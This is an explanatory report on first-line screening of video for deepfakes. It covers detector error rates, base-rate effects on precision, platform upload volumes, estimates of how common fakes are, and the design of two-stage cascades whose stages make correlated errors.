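# Screening video for deepfakes: how a fast first-line filter works, how accurate and robust it must be, and what should follow it

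## What is the difference between screening a video and verifying it?

A deepfake is a video in which a machine-learning model has altered or invented a real person's face, voice or actions. The word first referred to face-swapped clips, but its meaning has since broadened. *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026) uses it for nearly any image, video or sound that AI has made or changed. This report keeps to the narrower definition in the first sentence and uses "AI-generated video" for any video that a generative model produced from start to finish, whether or not it shows a real person. A generated clip of a sitting president is therefore both a deepfake and an AI-generated video, while a generated clip of a flood in a fictional town is only an AI-generated video.

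Screening, the job of a first-line filter, is a quick check of every video, done only to choose which ones get a closer look. Forensic verification is a slow, documented examination of one video, and its result has to hold up in public or in court. Most detection research is about whether a given clip is real, but a platform that receives far more video than anyone can examine first has to decide which clips to verify.

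### The main kinds of fake video

Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, sort fakes by what the maker changes.

A face swap puts one person's face on another person's body. The software keeps the pose, expression, head movement and lighting of the original footage and replaces only the identity. Many detectors look for slight blending or warping errors where the new face meets the original frame.

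Re-enactment, by contrast, keeps the person's identity and changes their behaviour. A second video or a live performer drives the target's expressions and head movements, often through a three-dimensional model of the face. Any single frame can look right even when the geometry of the face drifts between frames. Lip-sync is a more limited form of re-enactment. Software redraws the area around the mouth to match a new soundtrack, often in a cloned voice, and the rest of the picture may be authentic.

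Full generation needs no footage of the event. Models such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 can produce a whole scene from a written description. Many of these models use diffusion. During training, the model learns how noise degrades real video, and it then runs that process backwards to turn noise into a picture. Gazis and colleagues describe this as a shift from tampering with evidence to fabricating events.

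The differences matter for detection because a fully generated clip has no join between real and fake footage. Erokhin and Komendantova warn that a detector tuned to traces of face swapping may fail on the output of a diffusion model. Gazis and colleagues attribute many failures in real deployments to treating deepfake detection as a single problem.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A typical detector is a neural network trained on labelled examples of real and fake video. It takes in some frames, sometimes with the sound, and returns a score that is higher for videos that resemble the fakes in its training data. The score can be read as a probability only if someone has calibrated the detector by comparing its scores with known outcomes and adjusting them to match. After calibration, nine in ten videos that score 0.9 should be fake.

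The detector flags every video that scores above a threshold chosen by its operator. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real videos, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both missed fakes and false alarms requires a better detector.

The table shows one detector at two thresholds. The figures are invented. They assume 1,000 videos, of which 20 are fake.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
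|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 19 | 12 |
| Fakes missed | 1 | 8 |
| Real videos flagged | 49 | 5 |
| Real videos left alone | 931 | 975 |
| Sensitivity | 19 of 20 = 95% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| Specificity | 931 of 980 = 95% | 975 of 980 = 99.5% |
| Precision | 19 of 68 = 28% | 12 of 17 = 71% |

Sensitivity is the share of fake videos that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of real videos that it leaves unflagged. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, and it is 5% at the low threshold. Precision is the share of flagged videos that are fake. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of fakes among all videos checked, here 2%.

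At the low threshold, only 28% of the flagged videos are fake, even though the detector correctly classifies about 95% of the fakes and 95% of the real videos. Real videos outnumber fakes by 49 to 1, so the roughly 5% of real videos flagged by mistake outnumber the fakes it catches. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, therefore depends on how common fakes are as well as on the detector, and a vendor who quotes a precision is also assuming a prevalence. Plain accuracy, the share of all videos that the detector classifies correctly, is a worse guide. It is 95% at the low threshold, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98%.

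Another measure, the AUC (short for "area under the curve"), doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake video a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors in a research paper, but it pools the results at every threshold, including many that nobody would use, so two detectors with the same AUC can behave quite differently at the setting an operator needs. Erokhin and Komendantova point to a more practical measure in OpenMFC, a public evaluation that the US standards agency NIST runs. It reports the share of manipulated items that a system catches when its false-alarm rate is 5%. In the table, that share would be 95%.

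Human screening, like software, involves a trade-off between missed fakes and false alarms. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) examines how well crowds of paid online workers spot deepfakes, and shows that this trade-off depends on how their votes are combined. A simple majority vote rarely flags an authentic video. Dempster–Shafer aggregation, which pools uncertain evidence from several sources, catches more fakes but raises more false alarms. The paper recommends the majority vote where a wrong flag would have serious consequences, and finds the extra false alarms acceptable where the aim is to find candidates for later verification.

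### Two jobs with different standards

A screening system has a fraction of a second to flag a video for closer review or let it pass. A flag only puts the video in a smaller group to be checked, and a pass only means that no one will spend more time on it, so neither is a finding about whether the video is fake. Because no one has to defend either outcome in court, the filter can give a score without an explanation.

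Forensic verification starts with a question about a particular file. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which publishes standards for forensic examiners, describes the process in *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* (2024, version 23-V-001-1.2). Before testing, the examiner establishes who has held the file and which camera supposedly made it. If that camera or another of the same model is available, the examiner records sample files with it for comparison. The tests then cover the file's internal structure, its metadata, signs that it was compressed twice, the consistency of shadows and motion in the scene, and the faint noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves on its frames. The examiner should run every applicable test and not rely on any single one. The methods must be repeatable, and a second examiner with comparable training must review the work.

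The examination produces a reasoned opinion that the file is consistent with an original, that it is inconsistent with one, or that the evidence is inconclusive. The report must explain any observation that conflicts with that opinion. SWGDE notes that even when an examiner can establish that a file came straight from a camera, the scene may have been staged.

Verifying a video is expensive. NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), a guide from an American association of court leaders, puts the price of a digital forensic expert at from a few hundred dollars for hourly consulting to several thousand for a project, and more in high-profile cases. Judging by those prices, an easy file probably takes hours of work and a hard one takes days.

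A case from Georgia shows why a screening flag should not be treated as a verdict. Wojciak and anlen (2025) describe it in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, which reports on cases from a rapid-response network that the human-rights group WITNESS runs for journalists and fact-checkers. A detection tool flagged as AI-manipulated a video that had served as evidence in a legal proceeding against protesters. The network's experts found that the tool had reacted to some blurred areas and to a red circle that an editor had drawn to mark an important spot. The flag was fine as a screening result, since the file did contain alterations and a person then looked at it, but treating it as a verdict would have discredited the evidence for no good reason.

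Courts are likely to resist such verdicts anyway. *86% fake*, by the law firm Kennedys, notes that opponents may use the American rule on expert testimony to challenge a proprietary detector that gives a confidence score but no audit trail. Under that rule, courts consider whether a method is testable and has a known error rate. Establishing such an error rate requires a common test, and NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes a programme to evaluate deepfake detectors for forensic use. The US government's AI Action Plan suggests turning that programme into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark.

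### How medicine divides the work

Medicine has long separated screening from diagnosis. HealthKnowledge's *Differences between screening and diagnostic tests and case finding*, a public-health teaching text, explains how the two differ. Screening tests go to large numbers of people without symptoms, so they have to be simple, and doctors set the threshold for high sensitivity to avoid missing disease. Diagnostic tests go to people who have symptoms or have screened positive. They may be invasive and costly, and the threshold favours specificity. WHO guidance states that a tuberculosis screening test identifies the people most likely to be ill and is not meant to diagnose. A positive result must always lead to a further step, such as a laboratory test for the bacterium.

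Oregon State University's *Screening and Diagnostic Testing* notes that the same test is often used for both screening and diagnosis, and that the difference lies in the context. This also applies to a deepfake detector. At the low threshold in the table, a platform that uses the detector as a filter cuts 1,000 videos to 68 and misses one fake, which works very well if a better method then examines the 68. A newspaper that published the 68 flags as findings would wrongly call 49 real videos fake. Raising the threshold would not make the flags safe to publish, because 5 of 17 would still be false, and it would make the detector a poor filter, because it would miss 8 of the 20 fakes. A forensic examiner could still use the detector's score as one test among several.

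The comparison is weaker in two places. First, doctors can usually measure a screening test against what HealthKnowledge's *Statistical aspects of screening tests* calls a gold standard, a test that the profession treats as definitive even if it is too unpleasant or expensive to give to everyone. Video has no such test. For example, the WITNESS network's detection models could not reach a conclusion about a clip of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky because the resolution was too low. Without a gold standard, published sensitivities come mostly from collections whose makers know which videos are fake, and nobody can count the fakes that a filter has missed on a live platform. Second, fakes, unlike the tuberculosis that a chest X-ray screens for, are made by people who can try them on a detector and adjust them to get past it.

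### The case for a first-line filter

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely*, consider it impractical to run a model with billions of parameters on every clip that a real service receives. They propose a cascade, in which a check that needs little computation runs on every clip and a more demanding one runs only on clips whose first score is inconclusive. Passing a clip to the next check is called escalation. Erokhin and Komendantova also see a place for small, fast networks in the first pass over uploads, but they add that such networks are less accurate and handle unfamiliar fakes less well.

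*Scalable, Energy-Efficient Optical-Neural Architecture for Multiplexed Deepfake Video Detection* (Kashani, Chen and Ozcan, 2026) makes the case most fully. It describes an optical processor built at UCLA for this purpose, and claims that a filter can let almost no fakes through while using little energy and handling many videos at once. It also claims that a specificity of about 96% is acceptable, because a more advanced model will check whatever the filter flags and the extra work will be minimal. Among the 980 real videos in the table, that specificity would mean about 40 false flags, twice the number of fakes. Whether this is a minimal burden depends on how much video there is and how much work each check takes.

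Videomaker's *NVIDIA’s deepfake detector scores video in 22 milliseconds* describes a tool that NVIDIA offers to newsrooms as an extra signal for deciding which clips to review first. NVIDIA does not present it as a substitute for verification.

Kashani and colleagues' last claim concerns adversarial perturbations, which are changes to a video too small for a viewer to notice that make a detector misjudge it. The usual digital detectors are vulnerable to them, and a cascade makes this weakness worse. The better model can correct the filter's false alarms, but it never receives a fake that the filter has let pass, so an attacker only has to beat the filter. Kashani and colleagues reply that part of their system's computation happens in light passing through hardware, and that an attacker would have to measure the hardware's physical settings very precisely to copy it.

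## How much video is there to check, and how much of it is fake?

People upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube on an average day, according to an April 2025 figure on YouTube's press page. Meta receives over 1 billion video uploads a day, according to its engineering post of 2 March (Meta, 2026), which does not name the apps. An earlier post, *Virtual Video Files at Scale* (Meta, 2023), reports billions a day across Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and Oculus headsets, so the newer total may also include private messages and live broadcasts.

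TikTok's reports on rule enforcement suggest that users upload roughly 400 million videos a day. IT-Online reports that TikTok removed 184,012,576 videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of everything uploaded, which implies about 37 billion uploads in 90 days. Because TikTok rounds the percentage, the daily figure could be anywhere from about 370 to 450 million. This fits the "hundreds of millions" of posts a day that Adam Presser, TikTok's head of trust and safety, cited to reporters in July 2025, according to Asia Business Daily.

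Together the three companies take in at least 1.4 billion videos a day, or about 16,000 every second.

### Uploads, live streams and calls

Uploaded files are the easiest kind of video to screen because the whole video exists before anyone watches it. Meta already decodes each upload and re-encodes it in several versions to suit different connections, and a filter could check the frames at that point. If a check takes longer, the platform can publish the video and take it down later, but people can watch it until then. TikTok often does this. Of the videos it removed in South Africa in early 2026, it took down 94.9% within 24 hours of posting. In Nepal, the figure was 86.5% (Diplomat Nepal, 2026).

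A live stream has no finished file to check, so a detector has to score the picture while the stream runs. A flag raised after twenty minutes doesn't protect people who have already watched. There is no official total for live streams, but IT-Online reports that TikTok warned or demonetised 58.2 million live sessions in the first quarter of 2026, which hints at the scale.

Calls leave the least time for screening, because the warning has to reach the person on the line before they send money or give up a password. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, sets a target of less than a second for scam calls. Nobody publishes a total for video calls either.

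### What counts as a positive?

A prevalence figure means little without a definition of what the filter should detect. That could be any video made with AI, any video that falsely shows a real person, or any video that is harmful or unlawful. A generated clip of a cat playing the piano fits only the first definition. A face swap in a comedy sketch shows a real person falsely but may harm nobody. A genuine intimate recording that a former partner posts without consent is harmful but involves no AI.

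*Position* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on AI-made intimate images, treats "synthetic" and "harmful" as separate properties. Lack of consent makes a sexual image abusive, and a detector that separates real from synthetic images cannot measure consent. Knowing that the image is fake also does little to help its subject.

#### Video made with AI

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) provides the most direct measurement, based on a manual review of TikTok and Instagram search results in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the TikTok results in Spain contained AI-made imagery. The shares in Germany and Poland were similar, and Instagram had far less. More than 80% of the synthetic imagery looked photorealistic. Not every post was clearly synthetic or real. In the first of two rounds, 60 of the 183 synthetic TikTok posts also contained ordinary footage,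 and the coders could not classify 3.65% of the TikTok content. The larger problem is that a ranking system selects the search results, so the synthetic share of uploads could be much higher or lower than a quarter.

TikTok's labels suggest it is much more. In November 2025, TikTok (2025) said it had labelled over 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated. By July 2026, the total had passed 3 billion (ChannelX, 2026). The difference is 1.7 billion in about eight months, or roughly 7 million a day, a little under 2% of the estimated uploads. The labels come from creators, from TikTok's own detection models and from metadata that some AI tools write into their files. They miss AI videos that the maker did not declare and the detectors did not catch. Some labels must also be wrong, and some may be on older videos. The true share of uploads is probably above 2%, but it is hard to say by how much.

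Another approach is to count the videos that generators produce. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) recorded every public video on the feed of OpenAI's Sora for 54 days and tracked a counter on the website of another generator, HeyGen, for 90. They estimated that these two services produce about 133 million videos a year. Adding figures disclosed by six other providers brought the total to 6.2 billion, and a model based on that total gave estimates of up to 9.5 billion, or 17 to 26 million videos a day. Grok Imagine alone accounts for well over half of the 6.2 billion, while the researchers' own measurements account for only about 2%.

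If users posted each of those videos once, on YouTube, TikTok or one of Meta's apps, the videos would make up less than 2% of uploads to those platforms. The agreement with TikTok's labels is encouraging but may be luck, because many generated clips are never posted and others are posted several times. Coignion and colleagues also count only video made from a written prompt. This excludes talking avatars and edits to existing footage, and therefore most face swaps and lip-sync.

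Hany Farid, a well-known specialist in manipulated media, gives a much higher number. He estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). This is an estimate, not a measurement. It also describes a different quantity, because it covers all kinds of content but only what many people see. A few clips get most of the views, so Farid could be right even if 98% of uploads were real.

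#### Real people shown falsely

No one has measured what share of uploads to any large platform are deepfakes in the sense used here. The closest figure comes from fact-checking. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), by Joseph O'Leary, reports that AI-generated false content is now nearly a quarter of everything the British charity checks. But fact-checkers pick items that are spreading and already look doubtful, so that share is closer to what a reviewer would see after filtering than to what the filter would screen. It also includes invented scenes with no real person in them. The Social Media Lab's *Deepfakes Tracker*, a searchable database at Toronto Metropolitan University, collects published fact-checks, so it has the same selection problem.

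#### Harmful or unlawful video

Enforcement figures give a rough minimum for the amount of fake video. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives 175.3 million removals for that quarter, again about 0.5% of uploads. TikTok removed 1.8% of those under its rule on edited media and AI-generated content, which is about 34,000 videos a day, or one upload in 11,000. This count includes only videos that TikTok found and judged to break its own rule, so it leaves out those the company missed and probably some AI-made videos removed under other rules, such as those on sexual content or fraud. No published figure gives the share of uploads that are unlawful.

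TikTok labels about 7 million AI videos a day and removes about 34,000 under its AI rule, so a detector that recognised AI-made video perfectly would still send reviewers roughly 200 clips for every one TikTok now removes under that rule. To find only the harmful ones, an operator also needs other information, such as who is in the video and what the caption claims. At a prevalence of one in 11,000, even a good detector's flags would be mostly false alarms.

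Harmful videos may make up a very large share of deepfakes, though not of uploads overall. Qiwei and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by the company Security Hero that up to 98% of deepfake videos are pornographic.

### Did researchers build detectors for the wrong fakes?

Raza argues that most deepfake research took its idea of the threat from 2017 to 2019, when people worried that a fake video of a politician would swing an election or destroy trust in video evidence. Researchers built their test collections around that threat, and later researchers reused the collections because reviewers knew them. In Raza's account, the fakes that did the most damage turned out to be intimate images of private people and cloned voices on the phone.

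To test this, Raza ran 40 keyword searches on OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly work, and got 13,159 records. Filters for relevance, citations and place of publication cut these to 438 papers from 2017 to 2025. A program then scored each title and abstract against a weighted keyword list for each kind of threat and assigned the paper to the category where it scored highest. Ties went to the rarer category, which worked against Raza's thesis. Forty-nine papers, including surveys and work on watermarks, fitted no category. The table shows the other 389, the 13 widely cited benchmarks (shared test collections) that Raza sorted the same way, and examples of recorded harm.

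| Threat | Papers | Benchmarks | Harm on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swaps and talking heads of public figures | 276 (71.0%) | 10 | No documented case of a fake video deciding a 2024 election |
| Cloned voices | 111 (28.5%) | 3 | Scam calls to families and finance staff |
| Intimate images of private people | 1 | 0 | AI-made child abuse videos seen by one British charity: 13 in 2024, 3,443 in 2025 |
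| Fakes in live calls and streams | 0 | 0 | $25 million lost after one video call |
| Fakes passed around in private messages | 1 | 0 | Pupils targeted at more than 500 South Korean schools |

The voice papers are less useful than their number suggests, because nearly all of them test recorded speech and not a live phone line.

Nobody checked the program's sorting by hand, but Raza calculates that public-figure video would still account for about half even if the program had misplaced every doubtful paper. The sample also has few papers from security conferences, where work on intimate images is more likely to appear. Qiwei and colleagues found the same gap in 39 of the most cited papers on defences against fakes. Of these, 34 never mention AI-made intimate images, five mention them in passing, and none presents a defence designed for them.

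The label "public figure" is a more serious weakness. Raza's category includes any paper that relies mainly on the standard face-manipulation collections, and some of those, including the DeepFake Detection Challenge set, show paid actors rather than public figures. The count is therefore good evidence that researchers work on recorded video of faces, but weaker evidence that they work on politicians.

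A detector that can catch the best public fakes might also catch cruder private ones, but this is untested. Raza looked for papers that trained a detector on the standard face collections and then tested it on intimate images, live phone audio or messaging apps, and found none. Raza also notes that these detectors lose much of their accuracy even when moved from one face collection to another.

The harm figures are rougher than the paper counts. The British charity is the Internet Watch Foundation, which looks for child abuse imagery online. Its 260-fold rise starts from 13 videos and depends on what its analysts come across. Raza also counts 22,364 complaints involving synthetic media to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025, but many victims never complain. Papers and complaints also can't be compared directly. Raza claims only that the figures show a direction, and they support that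 claim.

Raza argues that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users caught most of the documented fakes in the 2024 elections, and that the platforms' transparency reports don't show detectors in use on anything like the necessary scale. Raza therefore doubts that detectors are the reason no election disaster came that year. Raza takes more seriously the objection that a disaster may still come, and proposes moving effort towards the neglected harms without ending work on political fakes.

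### Harms that never reach a public upload queue

A filter on public uploads would have made no difference in the most expensive case in the table, because nothing was uploaded. In 2024 a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup authorised the $25 million transfer after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. A detector would have had to run during the call, on the employee's computer or at the company that carried the call. Most voice scams include no video to check.

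The South Korean fakes spread mainly through group chats on apps like Telegram. There were thousands of victims, and more than 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. Some private video passes through a large company's servers, as Meta's count for Messenger and WhatsApp shows, but the company can't see the contents of messages that are end-to-end encrypted. Raza therefore wants small detectors that run on the phone before the app encrypts the file. Such a detector would still be a first-line filter, but it would be limited by the phone's battery and memory.

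The reason to screen public uploads anyway is that it limits how far a fake spreads. O'Leary reports that the 112 AI-made or AI-altered items in a study by Full Fact and the University of Westminster had tens of millions of views, an average of well over 100,000 each. Few private chats can reach that many people. Some fraud also needs a large audience, because the swindler has to reach many strangers to find the few who will pay. Qiwei and colleagues mention fake Elon Musk endorsements of an investment scheme, which led to losses in the billions.

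The argument is weaker for intimate images. Qiwei and colleagues describe how abuse moved to Telegram and to platforms that ignore the law after Britain made it a crime to share such images. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, the models reappeared on another site, Hugging Face. Moving to a smaller channel does reduce how many strangers see an image. But if a pupil's classmates are passing one around, it has already reached the audience that matters most, and no filter on public video would have checked the file. Nobody has measured how much of the total harm happens in public and how much in private.

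## How accurate must a first pass be?

How accurate a first pass must be depends on how rare fakes are. Based on TikTok's figures, AI-made videos seem to make up around 2% of its uploads, while it removes about one in 11,000 uploads under its AI rule. If a detector flagged 99% of fakes and 1% of real videos, two in three of its flags would be correct at the 2% rate, but fewer than one in a hundred would be at the one-in-11,000 rate.

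### From error rates to precision

Suppose a filter checks N videos and a share p of them are fake. The filter flags a share s of the fakes (its sensitivity) and a share f of the real videos (its false-positive rate). That makes N × p × s correct flags and N × (1 − p) × f false ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

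This is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The chance that a video is fake is the prevalence, p, before the check and the precision after a flag. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. At 1% prevalence, only about 48% of the items it flags are synthetic.

The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a video is fake by s divided by f. In the example, a flag multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 90, giving 90 to 99, or a 48% probability. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the prevalence, even when the filter catches every fake.

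Judging a flag by the detector's error rates alone, without considering how common deepfakes are, is an example of the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the fallacy with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

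Axelsson was writing about software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. A small network might produce a million log records a day, of which about 20 come from attacks. Even software that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would react to them. An automated cascade avoids that last problem because a program checks the flags, so the main harm from low precision is the extra checking.

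### Test collections full of fakes

The test collections used in detector research hide the problem because they reverse the proportions of a real stream. *SoK* (Layton, Tucker and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) found that fakes are a majority in most deepfake collections, whereas attacks are a minority in most collections used to test intrusion detectors. Speech collections are the most lopsided, at about 88% fake. Video collections are less so, but the one described in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) is 82% fake, calculated from the paper's figures.

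The share of fakes in the training data also affects how a detector performs. Layton and colleagues trained the speech detector RawNet2 on data that was 90% fake and ran it on almost 150,000 recordings of real speech. It flagged 54% of them as fake. When they added enough real speech to reduce the share of fakes in training to 25%, it flagged 0.09%. Some of that improvement may come from familiarity, since the added speech and part of the test came from the same audiobook collection. More real speech in training also made the detectors catch fewer fakes.

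The paper's main example is a call centre that takes 4,400 calls a month, of which 1 in 1,074 is fake. That is about four fakes. The detector with the best published score catches all four and raises 1,182 false alarms, so about one alarm in 300 is right. A much simpler model catches two and raises 387 false alarms, which is about one in 200. (The paper prints 38 for the simpler model, but the slides that Layton and colleagues presented give 387, and that fits the model's false-positive rate of 8.8%.)

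The simpler model has the better precision, but it would be the worse first-line filter, because it lets half the fakes through.

Layton and colleagues leave the choice to the call centre, because one with few staff might prefer fewer alarms. If someone can check 40 alarms a day, the top-ranked detector is the better filter.

The example is also unnecessarily harsh on that detector because it uses the default threshold, at which the detector flags 27% of real speech. The detector's published ranking is based on its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real items wrongly flagged. Layton and colleagues measured this at 4.14%. At that threshold, the detector would raise about 182 false alarms a month and still catch all four fakes in most months. Precision would rise to only about 2%.

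All of this concerns audio, but the same arithmetic applies to video because Bayes' rule uses only the number of fake and real items and the share of each that the detector flags. An operator has to measure the error rates again on video because the audio rates don't carry over.

### One filter, a million videos

Kashani and colleagues report that their optical filter had a sensitivity of 99.86% and a specificity of 95.72% on face-swap clips. The table applies those rates to a million videos, then adds a second check that catches 99% of the fakes it receives and clears 99% of the real videos, with errors independent of the filter's.

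| Out of a million videos | 1% fake | 0.1% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes in the stream | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Fakes the filter flags | 9,986 | 999 |
| Real videos the filter flags | 42,372 | 42,757 |
| All flags | 52,358 | 43,756 |
| Precision of the filter | 19% | 2.3% |
| Fakes still flagged after the second check | 9,886 | 989 |
| Real videos still flagged after the second check | 424 | 428 |
| Precision after the second check | 96% | 70% |

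On a test collection that was 82% fake, the same filter would have a precision of 99%.

The second check improves precision so much because its flag multiplies the odds that a video is fake by another 99. But precision is still too low when fakes are very rare. If one video in 11,000 is fake, the million videos contain about 91 fakes, and the second check raises precision from the filter's 0.2% to only 17%.

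The cascade can't catch more fakes than the filter does, because the second check receives only the videos that the filter flags. The filter flags 9,986 of the 10,000 fakes and the second check misses about 100 of those, so the cascade catches 98.9%. If the filter had caught only 90%, even a perfect second check would have left the total at 90%. An operator who wants to catch 95% of fakes with this second check needs a filter that catches at least 96%.

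### When both checks make the same mistakes

If the two checks make errors independently, the second wrongly flags 1% of the filter's false alarms, the same share as for any other real video. This assumption is optimistic, because a real video that one detector misclassifies is often unusual in a way that leads others to misclassify it too.

In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 clips, including some real ones with ordinary camera faults, such as a lens hunting for focus or grain in low light. On those clips, the false-positive rate rose by 39 percentage points for one detector, D3, and by about 20 points each for two others, SPLIT and VideoFACT. D3 and SPLIT look at how the picture changes over time, while VideoFACT looks for forensic traces, so choosing detectors of different types doesn't guarantee independent errors.

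The next table shows the effect on the million videos. The second check still catches 99% of the fakes it receives. The only thing that changes is the share of the filter's false alarms that it repeats.

| False alarms the second check repeats | Precision at 1% fake | Precision at 0.1% fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 96% | 70% |
| 10% | 70% | 19% |
| 23% (complete overlap) | 50% | 9% |

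The last row is the worst case. The second check wrongly flags about 1% of all real videos, or 9,900 at 1% prevalence, and here the filter wrongly flags all of these too. Precision is then no better than if the second check had run alone on every video, so the filter only saves computation.

An operator might estimate how many fakes the filter misses by running the second check on a sample of the videos the filter passed. If both checks tend to miss the same fakes, the estimate will be too low.

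Evidence from still images suggests that the error could be large. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten specialised detectors, among other systems, on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online. All ten detectors missed the same 94 images. If their errors had been independent, their individual miss rates would have led to about 23 shared misses. Kimi, a vision-language model (one that takes in pictures and text and answers in text), caught 57% of the 600 images but only 34% of those 94. An operator who used Kimi to audit the ten detectors, and assumed that it caught 57% of the images they all missed, would have estimated 56 such misses instead of 94.

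Two checks can also fail together because they depend on the same component. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) built an image detector that combines five scores, three of which depend on the same preparation step. When they gave it an image only three pixels high, that step failed and all three scores were lost. The two remaining scores both indicated a real image, yet the combined system gave a 99.9% probability that the image was AI-generated. In a video cascade, both stages could fail in this way if they use the same face-finding program.

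### Is a specificity of 96% good enough?

Kashani and colleagues argue that at this specificity, false positives will place a minimal burden on the next stage. This is reasonable compared with having no filter, since the second check only has to examine about 5% of the videos.

A false-positive rate of 4.28% would still produce about 856,000 false flags a day from YouTube's 20 million daily uploads, and about 60 million from the 1.4 billion videos that YouTube, Meta and TikTok receive daily. Reviewing YouTube's false flags alone, at one minute each, would take about 1,800 people working full-time. The burden is minimal only if the second check is automatic and needs little enough computation to run on one upload in twenty.

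That burden depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. In the million-video example at 1% prevalence, cutting the filter's sensitivity from 99.86% to 90% would reduce the number of flags by only 2%, while halving its false-positive rate would reduce it by 40%. Prevalence also has little effect, since with a tenth as many fakes the filter would still raise 84% as many flags.

The filter's accuracy target should therefore be based on how many videos the second stage can check. Suppose it can check 1% of uploads, and 0.1% of uploads are fake. The filter's false-positive rate must then stay below about 0.9%, which means a specificity of at least 99.1%. With the filter that has 95.72% specificity, the second stage would receive 43,756 flags per million videos but could check only 10,000. If it chose among them at random, the system would catch about 23% of the fakes, despite the filter's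 high sensitivity.

Kashani and colleagues also consider a further loss of specificity acceptable in exchange for lower energy use. In their tests, a smaller version of the filter's digital part saved about 93 millijoules per video and lowered specificity by about 11 points. Over a million videos, that saves 93 kilojoules and adds about 107,000 false flags. Total energy use falls only if each extra check uses less than about 0.9 joules, which a 700-watt graphics chip consumes in little more than a thousandth of a second. A large second-stage model would use more than that per check, so total energy use would rise.

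### Which measures suit a screen?

A program can get high accuracy by never flagging anything when fakes are rare, or by flagging everything when most of the test items are fake. *VendorBench-100* (2026) uses a set of images that is 79% fake, so a model that always answers "fake" gets 79% accuracy and also does well on F1, a common score that combines precision and sensitivity. In the test by Liu and colleagues, where 70% of the clips were fake, none of the 18 detectors was more accurate than a model that always answers "fake" would be.

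Two detectors can also have the same accuracy but make very different errors. On 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them fake, Singh and colleagues' combined system and one of its component detectors both scored 94.7%. The component caught 90% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the real faces, while the combined system caught 96% and wrongly flagged 6.6%. If 1% of the pictures were fake, precision would be 57% for the component and 13% for the combined system.

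The equal error rate measures a detector's errors at a single threshold, which an operator has no particular reason to use. Two of the speech models that Layton and colleagues tested have similar equal error rates, 25.5% and 22.9%. At their default thresholds, the first catches fewer than half the fakes and flags 9% of real speech, while the second catches 95% of fakes and flags 42% of real speech.

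AUC can be just as misleading. D3 had the highest AUC in Liu and colleagues' test, at 0.69, but with its threshold set to flag 1% of real videos, it caught only 1.3% of the fakes, about what random guessing would achieve. WaveRep had a lower AUC, 0.64, but caught 14%. AUC also doesn't reflect prevalence. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives the example of a defence against fake calls that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of honest calls. When attacks drop from one call in 100 to one in 10,000, its precision falls from 47.6% to 0.9%, but its AUC stays the same.

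Operators should also distrust claims about the share of passed videos that are real, because that share is high whenever fakes are rare. If 1% of videos are fake and a filter misses a tenth of them, 99.9% of the videos it passes can still be real.

The most useful single figure is sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate, which NIST's OpenMFC evaluation reports. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports it at a 1% rate, because wrongly flagging authentic media is harmful in moderation. That reasoning suits a system whose flags have consequences. For a first-line filter, it is better to choose the rate by how much video the second stage can handle, and the right rate could be 4% or 0.1%. At 1%, none of Liu and colleagues' 18 detectors caught more than 15% of the fakes, so no cascade that began with one of them could catch more than that either.

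Developers should also report precision at several prevalences. Facebook made an early attempt at this in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (2019), which multiplies the false alarms in a test by a factor reflecting how much rarer fakes are in real traffic. Layton and colleagues recommend giving results for prevalences ten times higher and ten times lower than expected. They also ask researchers to publish the raw scores, so that an operator can work out the error rates at any threshold. For a cascade, developers should run both stages on the same videos and report how often both make the same mistake.

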